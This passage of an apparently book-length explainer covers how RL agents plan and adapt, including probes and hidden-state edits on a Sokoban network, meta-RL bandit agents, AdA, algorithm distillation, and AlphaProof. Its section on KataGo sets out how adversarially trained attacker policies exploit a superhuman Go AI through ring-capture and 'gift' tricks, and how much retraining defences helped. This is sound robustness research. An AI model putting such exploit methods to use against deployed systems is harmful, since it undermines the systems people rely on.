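A successful probe shows that the network's hidden state contains information about future moves, but not that the network uses this information to choose them. Researchers test whether it does with an intervention. They change the hidden state so that the probe reads a different plan, leave the weights and the screen unchanged, and check whether the agent follows the new plan.

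To make the probe read "left" at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's numbers for "left" (w) to the network's numbers there (g). This raises the total for "left" from w·g to w·g + w·w, and w·w is always positive. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The edits marked the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the correct direction. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random numbers of similar size.

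| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe's numbers | Agent's path, random numbers | Box's route, probe's numbers | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits also worked fairly often, and their success varied widely from one set of random numbers to another. Some of the effect may therefore come from merely disrupting the short route. Disruption alone can't explain the box results in the third layer, where the probe's numbers worked about 20 times as often as random ones. Edits could also help the agent. With no time to wait, it failed all 200 levels in another set with corridor traps, but it solved some of them when the researchers added the way into the corridor to its plan.

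All these levels were built for the experiments. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested edits at 24,000 points in hard levels from the standard collection, with more mixed results. Editing a box's planned direction changed what the agent did with it in 49.3 per cent of cases. The edits tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious trap, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. A probe for the agent's own direction predicted it fairly well, with an F1 of 0.72, but edits based on the probe worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases. The probe's accuracy alone would therefore have led to a large overestimate of how much the representation it reads affects the agent's moves.

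In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a reason for the weaker results. The probes had combined numbers that drive the moves with others that merely vary along with them. They inspected 96 of the network's grids and identified 59 that hold planned paths. Editing the grids for box paths changed the agent's action in 86.3 per cent of cases. For the agent's own path the figure was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe under the more generous scoring. The figure for the agent's path was lower than for boxes partly because that path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

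They also erased what the 59 path grids had carried over from the previous step, and the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Doing it to 37 path grids chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference between path grids and other grids isn't due to their number.

### How the weights build a route

Because individual grids hold the paths, the researchers could trace how the weights build them. In the grid for "push a box right", some weights respond to the screen by putting positive values just to the right of a box and just to the left of a target. Other weights, in three-by-three blocks, copy a positive value to the next square along, so the path grows by about one square per layer. Weaker blocks copy the value into the grid for another direction, which lets the path turn, usually when it can't continue straight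 ahead.

Walls produce negative values. The blocks that extend a path also carry these values back along it, cancelling it square by square until another route can replace it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, each direction's grid suppresses the others, and the route with the stronger values remains. The researchers tested the effect of walls by turning the negative values positive. In one level, the planned route then ran through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the network from cancelling a path in 85.1 per cent of cases in the grids for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in the grids for moves coming soon.

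Whether this process counts as search depends partly on the definition. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best, because they couldn't find a value for each plan. But the later work found competing partial routes side by side and a mechanism for choosing between them. It seems fair to call this search, as long as the word doesn't imply that the network predicts the reward for each complete route.

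The network's choice of route also departs slightly from the reward. The agent loses points for every step, so the reward favours short routes, but the path grids don't measure length. The network tends to take the route that connects first, which is normally the shorter one. To separate length from order of connection, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. The CoinRun agent went wrong in a similar way, by following a stand-in that had matched the reward throughout training. The researchers call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

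### What lasts and what disappears at reset

The planning procedure is in the weights, so it is available for every level. Taufeeque and colleagues found from checkpoints that the weights through which competing routes suppress each other had taken their basic form after 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of training. Later training mostly made these weights larger. Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of path grids and path-extending weights.

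The network stores its plan in the hidden state, and the plan applies to one arrangement of walls and boxes. As the agent moves, the network deletes completed steps. If researchers edit the hidden state to impose a poor route and then stop editing, the network usually replaces that route with a better one. Resetting the hidden state for a new level erases the plan, so with frozen weights the agent does not improve from one level to the next. The network uses its hidden state to work on the current puzzle, unlike agents that use theirs to learn from reward across trials, and it does so without the separate search program that a Go system runs.

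A change to the weights, by contrast, affects every level. On boards much larger than those used in training, planned paths fade before they connect. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, with no further training, the network could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. It had previously failed on any larger than 15 by 15. Larger multipliers sometimes helped but could also leave the plan stuck on a wrong path.

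### Beyond this puzzle and this network

The findings carry over in part to other networks that play Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a smaller version with one recurrent layer and one pass per move. It also improved its plans while waiting and walked in loops, but it planned less far ahead. They also tested a deep network with no hidden state. This network still planned, and a probe could decode its planned box routes with an F1 of 0.845. But because it had no hidden state to carry a plan from one step to the next, it built its plan from scratch at every step and could not use waiting time to improve it.

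There is less evidence of planning in other games. Guez and colleagues trained the same kind of network successfully on several other puzzles and Atari games, but reported the waiting test only for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, and they cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

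Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route from either end, each push affects only nearby squares, and the network's grids match the board. A network with a different layout, or one trained on a task without a map, might learn another procedure or none. The detailed account of the weights covers only this network design in Sokoban, and it doesn't yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the route it chooses.

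## From bandit games to a robot hand: agents trained to adapt without weight changes

With frozen weights, the Sokoban agent plays its hundredth level no better than its first, because its hidden state holds only a plan for the current puzzle. But a recurrent network can also use its hidden state to learn from reward, if its training rewards doing so. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains networks this way, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks, until the network can learn a new task quickly with its weights frozen. Researchers call this trial-and-error improvement in the hidden state or context *in-context reinforcement learning*.

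*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for deep networks at about the same time. Both began with bandit problems, in which a player has a limited number of pulls on a set of slot machines, or arms, that each pay out at their own unknown rate.

### Why the updates favour a network that learns

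In both studies, the task changes from one training run to the next, and the network has to infer the current task from experience. At each step, its input includes its last action and the reward that followed. A run may include several attempts at the same task, and the hidden state carries over between them, resetting only when the task changes. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward of the run.

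Suppose each run consists of 100 pulls on two arms, and the program draws a new success rate for each arm at the start of every run, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A network that always pulls the same arm averages 50 successes. A player who knew the better arm in advance would average about 67, because the larger of two such random rates is 2/3 on average. A network can close part of this gap only if its choices depend on the rewards it received earlier in the run. Training strengthens this dependence because it brings in more reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance.

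The agent also learns to explore, although the training program gives no bonus for exploring. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this follows from the objective, because an agent that finds out early how the task works collects more reward in the rest of the run.

### The two-armed bandit, worked through

Before any pulls, each arm's expected success rate is 1/2. After s successes and f failures, it is

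expected rate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Suppose the first two pulls, both on arm A, fail. An arm with success rate p fails twice in a row with probability (1 − p)², so low rates are now more plausible than high ones. Weighting every possible rate by this probability gives an average of (1/12) ÷ (1/3) = 1/4, as in the formula. Arm B is still at 1/2, so the best policy now pulls B. (It would in fact have switched after the first failure, when A's expected rate fell to 1/3.)

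The failures change the counts but not the formula, so a network with frozen weights can switch arms in the same way if those weights compute something like the formula and its hidden state carries something like the counts.

The best policy also takes into account what a pull would reveal. Suppose A has had two successes and two failures, B is untried, and two pulls remain. Both arms have an expected rate of 1/2. If the player tries B and it succeeds, B's expected rate rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it. If B fails, the player goes back to A. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or about 1.08. Starting with A gives only about 1.04, because the player already knows more about A, and one more success would raise its expected rate only to 4/7.

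A policy is called Bayes-optimal if it makes the best use of the evidence in this way, given how the tasks are distributed. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a network trained by this method mimics the Bayes-optimal policy if training reaches its optimum. In practice, training may not reach that optimum.

### Frozen networks against standard algorithms

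Duan and colleagues compared their trained network with hand-designed bandit algorithms. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimated success rate of arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index scores each arm by its expected reward, including the value of learning more about it, and is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. The table gives the average number of successes over 1,000 new problems.

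| Pulls and arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 10 arms | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 10 arms | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could slightly outscore the standard algorithms in short games because most of those algorithms are designed for good results in the very long run. With 500 pulls and 50 arms, it got about 25 fewer successes than the Gittins index. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network layout to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched that method's score. The layout could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

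Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 recurrent units on two-armed bandits, with rates drawn as in the worked example. After 20,000 training runs of 100 pulls each, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on new problems. It lost less reward through wrong choices than UCB or Thompson sampling did, but more than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical setting may have done worse.

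Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in a 3D maze that it saw only as images. It had two attempts at each maze, with the target in the same place. In new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. When the researchers gave it three more attempts, the average rose to between 42 and 44 steps. Training had never rewarded it for remembering anything beyond a second attempt. Even on the second attempt, it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

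### What the learned procedure takes from its training tasks

A network trained this way learns a procedure suited to its training tasks, which can be very different from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues showed this with a bandit game that had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. In each run, one of the first ten arms, chosen at random, paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm has the lowest expected reward, 0.55 against 1.4 for any other. But a player who pulls it first can collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one and staying with the best would yield 11 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the best arm.

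In another experiment, the arms' rates changed quickly in some runs and slowly in others, and the network could infer which kind of run it was in only from its rewards. The researchers fitted its choices with a simple learning rule, whose learning rate sets how far each new reward shifts the estimates. The fitted rate was higher in the fast-changing runs. The training program's own learning rate was zero at this point, so the network had acquired a second learning rate, which it adjusted through its hidden state.

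The same method worked with photographs. In each episode, the agent chose repeatedly between two pictures it had never seen before, one of which always brought a reward. The best agents chose correctly from the second trial on, whichever picture they had tried first. But only 43 per cent of training runs reached this level with a two-layer recurrent network, and 26 per cent with a single layer.

### AdA: repeated attempts at new 3D tasks

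Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind applied the method on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), acts in a simulated 3D world that it sees in first person. Each task has a goal, some objects and rules for how the objects combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some or all of the rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. The agent earns reward only while the goal is satisfied.

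An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent's memory does not. In training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task. Its network is a transformer, which uses a stored record of earlier steps. The single-player version has 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. The training program favoured tasks with high estimated regret, as in the maze experiments that reduced goal misgeneralization. For the first four billion steps, it also trained AdA to match the choices of a smaller agent that had already learned from reward. Without this extra training, a large network did worse than a much smaller one.

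Bauer and colleagues tested the frozen agent, AdA, on 1,000 new tasks and gave it between 1 and 13 attempts. On over 80 per cent of the tasks, it scored higher on its last attempt when it had more attempts. In one task, a wrong pairing of objects leads to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations in its first attempts, then repeated the successful one with shorter routes. By the eighth attempt, it scored nearly as well as a copy whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks.

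The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human median over the first few attempts. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is more informative about the speed of improvement than about final skill. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in the training world.

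Adaptation depended heavily on the design of the memory. An ordinary recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt in this world, but it recovered most of the transformer's performance once it had access to stored activations. AdA also benefited from demonstrations, although its training had included none. When another agent controlled its body for the first attempt, AdA did better on later attempts than it did without the demonstration, but it still scored below the demonstrator.

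When AdA was trained with at most six attempts per task, it stopped improving after about 13 attempts at test time. The researchers then trained agents on up to 24 attempts and extended their memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200. These agents kept improving through runs of more than 30 minutes. Extending the memory without training on more attempts did not help, because the agent had never learned to use the additional memory.

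### Algorithm distillation: imitating a learner

The weights can also acquire a learning procedure by imitation. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved everything the agents did as they progressed from beginner to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. To predict well, it has to anticipate how a learner improves after the successes and failures in its context. Unlike the original agents, the transformer was trained only to match the recorded actions, not to earn reward.

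In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a nine-by-nine room. It knew its own position and had 20 steps per attempt. With frozen weights, the transformer improved over successive attempts at new goals until it was nearly optimal. It needed a context of two to four attempts to learn a near-optimal procedure. In most of the tasks, transformers trained only on expert play did not improve in this way.

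The transformer could also learn faster than the algorithm it imitated. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from the histories, each attempt in the data improved more on the one before it, and the transformer reproduced this faster improvement.

But the dark room is a narrow test. It has only 81 possible goals, and a single reward reveals where the goal is. A network could do well by simply returning to the place of the last reward, or wandering if there hasn't been one. This would also explain why copying experts failed. Expert histories contain almost no failures, so they offer few examples of changing behaviour when reward doesn't come. A network that follows this rule improves in context without having learned a general method for reinforcement learning.

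Two other tests were somewhat harder. In one, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions appeared in training, but the transformer still came close to the best possible score. The other test used a ten-armed bandit whose rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms in training and mostly on even-numbered arms in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as the standard algorithm it had imitated, so it had not simply memorised which arms gave rewards. Even so, the test tasks had the same form as the training tasks. A network that trained only on finding squares and then learned to open doors would be stronger evidence.

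### The robot hand and the reset test

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a recurrent network to turn a cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary solver program worked out the sequence of moves, and the network carried them out by flipping the whole cube to bring a new face to the top and by rotating the top face.

All training took place in simulation, which never matches a real hand exactly. The researchers therefore varied the simulation's physical parameters, and their program automatically widened the ranges as training went on. Each simulated hand and cube was in effect a new task, like a new bandit. The network couldn't measure the physics directly, but it could observe how the cube moved after each command. A network that used this evidence to adjust its grip would do better than one that treated every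 cube alike. Akkaya and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning.

To find out where the adaptation was stored, the researchers timed successive flips in simulation. The hand became faster over the first flips. When they reset the network's hidden state partway through, the flips slowed again, then sped up as the network rebuilt its hidden state. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the speedup must have depended on information accumulated in the hidden state.

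The policy controlling the robot hand adapts to different evidence than the bandit agents do. At test time, its input includes the positions of the cube and the fingertips, and the solver supplies the next move. The policy therefore only has to discover how this particular hand and cube respond, and doesn't need reward to work out what to do.

### Robots and safety in recent work

Research on robots in 2025 and 2026 covers both trial and error and teaching. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptation to the results of a robot's own actions from adaptation to instructions, demonstrations or corrections. In assembly, for instance, a robot may discover a tight fit by touching a part, or learn a new order for the parts from a demonstration. Both can change the robot's behaviour while its weights stay frozen, but only the first is learning by trial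 and error. As a basic test of whether the context matters, Huang and colleagues propose changing the evidence about the task while keeping the physical conditions the same, and checking that the behaviour changes to suit the new evidence. Their goals for research include robots that use experience to get better at learning the next task.

An agent that learns during use also makes mistakes during use, and these matter more for a robot than for a bandit player. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained agents that receive a reward and a cost after each action and are given a budget for the total cost of an attempt. Training penalises attempts whose expected cost exceeds the budget. In some tests, simulated vehicles had to find hidden goals among obstacles, in arrangements outside the training range. As the context grew, rewards rose and costs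 fell, with no change to the weights. Agents with a larger budget took more risks. The limit applies to the average cost, so a single attempt can still exceed it.

Tarasov and colleagues (2025) combined imitation with reward by adding a reinforcement learning objective to algorithm distillation. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025), which reviews this study, reports that performance improved by about 30 per cent over imitation alone.

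### What theory explains

The argument about Bayes-optimal policies describes what perfect training would produce, but not how a network's weights carry out a learning procedure or why gradient updates should find such weights. This is less puzzling for algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate a learner, than for agents such as AdA, which learn mainly from reward.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang studied a simpler problem, in which a transformer reads a record of situations and rewards and predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Earlier work had shown that training can lead to weights with which each layer carries out one round of temporal-difference learning. This is the same kind of correction as in Q-learning, but applied to the value of situations. In the simplest version, every layer updates the estimate for each situation by

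new estimate = old estimate + (reward + γ × estimate for next situation − old estimate)

The network computes the estimates as intermediate results, without changing its weights. In the three-cell corridor described earlier, each layer would carry the effect of the reward one cell further back from the goal. Given a record of the corridor, the transformer would therefore need only a single pass through three layers to compute the values that a Q-learning table reaches after three episodes.

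Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that the error shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows, and that these weights are among those that minimise the training loss. Training a network only to predict well can therefore produce a learning algorithm in its layers.

The proofs apply to a much simpler case than AdA. The transformer uses a simplified form of attention, and its input lists every situation along with the exact probabilities of what follows. It predicts rewards but doesn't choose actions, so the theory doesn't explain exploration. Even if an optimal set of weights exists, training may not find it. For example, the bandit network that fell short of the Gittins index had an architecture that could match it, but training on reward produced a worse strategy.

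### Unfamiliar tasks, changing conditions and finite memory

A procedure fitted to one family of tasks can work poorly on another. In their 2016 bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of arms whose success rates always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm was evidence that the other was good. These agents did better than agents trained on independent arms when tested on new pairs of this kind, but worse when tested on independent arms. In the worked example, such an agent would take two failures on A as evidence that B was good, even though A's results had no bearing on B. Broader training reduces this problem. AdA did better on new tasks when it trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, but it still failed at the tool task, which rarely appeared in its training world.

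Conditions can also change during use, and then a longer record may lead to worse choices. Suppose arm A has succeeded 40 times in 50 pulls but from then on fails on every pull, while B is untried. By the formula above, A's expected rate starts at 41/52, or about 0.79. It is still 0.66 after ten failures in a row, and it takes more than 30 to fall below B's 1/2. The formula is right for arms whose rates never change, and training only on such arms doesn't reward an agent for discounting old results. Agents trained on changing arms did learn to discount them.

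Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe adapting to a changing task as a problem of deciding which parts of the context are still valid. Old evidence can mislead an agent after a change and become useful again if the earlier conditions return. They argue that average scores on new tasks don't show whether an agent can handle such changes, and call for tests that change the task partway through and measure how quickly the agent recovers.

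Memory also limits how much an agent can learn during use. A transformer's computation grows with the square of its context length, and Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main obstacle to their method, because the context has to span several of them. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, an agent may need more experience than its context can hold to tell a good action from a lucky one. Once older steps drop out of the context, the agent can use them only if its remaining activations still reflect them.

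Even when an agent's memory is long enough, it is usually reset when the task ends. After a reset, AdA still has the general procedure in its weights but loses everything it discovered about the last task's rules, and would have to discover them again if the same task came back. Language-model agents can avoid part of this loss by saving notes on past attempts in files and reading them into their context later.

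## KataGo and AlphaProof: search at test time, without and with further training

Go programs play far better when they look ahead than when they follow their network's first suggestion. They look ahead using search code that engineers wrote, whereas the Sokoban network learned to plan inside its own layers. KataGo, one such Go program, searches with frozen weights, and opponents have beaten it repeatedly with the same trick. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, uses a similar search, but for hard problems it also trains its weights further before it answers. Both follow the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program.

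### A network that guides a search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero. Its network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and has two outputs. The first gives a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points and a pass). The second, the value, estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

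The search program uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the present position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that the network hasn't yet judged. The network judges that position once, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path. At each branch, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

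score = average value + c × network's probability × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

The constant c sets how widely the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. After ten simulations, A has had eight visits with an average value of 0.1, and B has had two with an average of 0.4. A's score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 3.16 / 9, or about 0.38, and B's is 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.16 / 3, or about 0.61, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stay the same, about 1,500 of the first 1,600 simulations will go through B, even though the network initially gave A the higher probability.

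AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. The training program adjusted the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the shares of visits, and its value closer to the final result of the game. If the logits were the trainable numbers, the gradient for each move would be its share of visits minus its current probability. For B, that is about 0.94 − 0.2 = 0.74. The policy-gradient rule scores only the action taken. The search supplies a target for every move, so a move that the network had underrated can gain a lot from a single position. The better network then makes the next searches stronger.

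After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to play some new ones more often. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and measured its strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Playing its most probable move without search, the network scored 3,055, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same weights scored 5,185. If each additional 200 points tripled the odds of winning, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the version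 with search.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish. The network's suggestions let it examine far fewer positions.

The search tree does not outlast the game. After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree that follows from the move played and discards the rest. By the last move, the tree covers only continuations of the final position, which are of no use in a new game. During training, the training program used the search results as targets for updating the weights. This doesn't happen at test time, so AlphaGo Zero starts the next game with the same weights whether it won or lost.

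### The attack on KataGo

An opponent who can practise against such a program therefore has an advantage, because only the opponent learns. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how large this advantage is in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which David Wu modelled on AlphaZero.

The researchers trained a second network, the attacker, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker chose its moves by tree search and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to KataGo's weights. Because it started from random weights and would have lost every game, it first played early checkpoints of KataGo that did not search. It then played stronger checkpoints, and after those, KataGo with more and more search.

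The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by luring it into passing too early. Training the attacker took only 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this trick without changing KataGo's weights, by adding a hand-written rule about when it may pass. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played.

They trained another attacker against the program with the new rule. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, enough to make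 it much stronger than the best human players.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games to the attacker. The attacker won 82 per cent of 50 games against a million visits per move and 72 per cent of 50 games against ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Search depends on the network's evaluation of the positions where each simulation stops. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, further simulations mostly repeat the error until some of them reach the capture.

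The attacker is otherwise a poor player that amateurs beat easily. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's and went into exploiting one flaw. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, playing without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the trick against several more Go programs.

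Self-play is probably part of the explanation. Both players use the same network and share its blind spot, so neither is likely to exploit a vulnerable ring that the other builds. The games then contain little evidence that the ring is in danger, much as the CoinRun levels contained no evidence that the coin mattered more than the right-hand wall.

### What retraining fixed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

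In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this contest through two later KataGo networks and built two defended programs. They estimate that 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play, so every program in the table except the vision transformer is well above that level. The transformer needs far more search and reaches about the level of top human players.

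| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
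| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. But the "gift" attacker exploited an entirely different weakness. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained under the rule and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. Training the gift attacker took 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

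In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training run. After further training, the ring attacker still beat the May 2024 network in more than half of games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, with 18 per cent of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits per move, each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the final version still lost 42 per cent of games to an attacker trained against it, even at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained without any of the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096,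 so the defence gave some lasting protection when KataGo searched more.

The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences unimportant, and a player who understands the trick can easily explain the defence to a novice. KataGo's updates mostly taught it to handle the kinds of ring it had trained on.

One suspected cause was the network's design. KataGo's network processed the board through small filters, so it might have learned to judge a group's safety by local patterns that don't work for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program had the same weakness and lost 2.5 per cent of games even to the original attacker, which had never played against it. This makes self-play a likelier cause than the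 filters, although a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid the problem.

According to KataGo's training site in September 2026, its public training run was going well with new transformer networks. The vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness. Among other defences, Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are still trying to learn how to beat it, so that they no longer face fixed weights.

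### AlphaProof: moves in a proof

AlphaProof does train during use, but to solve a problem rather than to resist an opponent. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At each point, AlphaProof receives what it may assume and what it still has to prove. Its action is a tactic, a short command for advancing the proof. Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and returns the new situation.

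Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so training favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into separate parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, but the return counts only the longest branch. If one part needs three tactics and another needs five, the return from that point is −5 rather than −8. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion weights to suggest tactics and estimate how many steps remain. As in AlphaZero, these outputs guide a tree search. AlphaProof builds a single tree for the whole attempt because it can return to any earlier point in the proof, whereas a Go program has to commit to a move and wait for the reply.

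The network first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. For the reinforcement learning stage, a language model translated roughly a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, though some translations were inaccurate. Even these were useful because AlphaProof could try to disprove them. The training program discarded failed attempts and trained the network to predict the tactics in the successful ones. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

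As training continued, AlphaProof needed less search to solve the same share of problems. The final network solved about 30 per cent of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier checkpoints could not reach that level even with vastly more search. Training had stored in the weights some of what the program previously had to find by searching.

### Training on the problem at hand

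AlphaProof's training program learns only from successful attempts, so an unsolved problem gives it nothing to learn from. Easier relatives of the problem can provide the missing successes. Hubert and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning, and it works as follows:

1. Google's language model Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. For a statement about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones. Ordinary code adds more variants by changing the assumptions or the conclusion.
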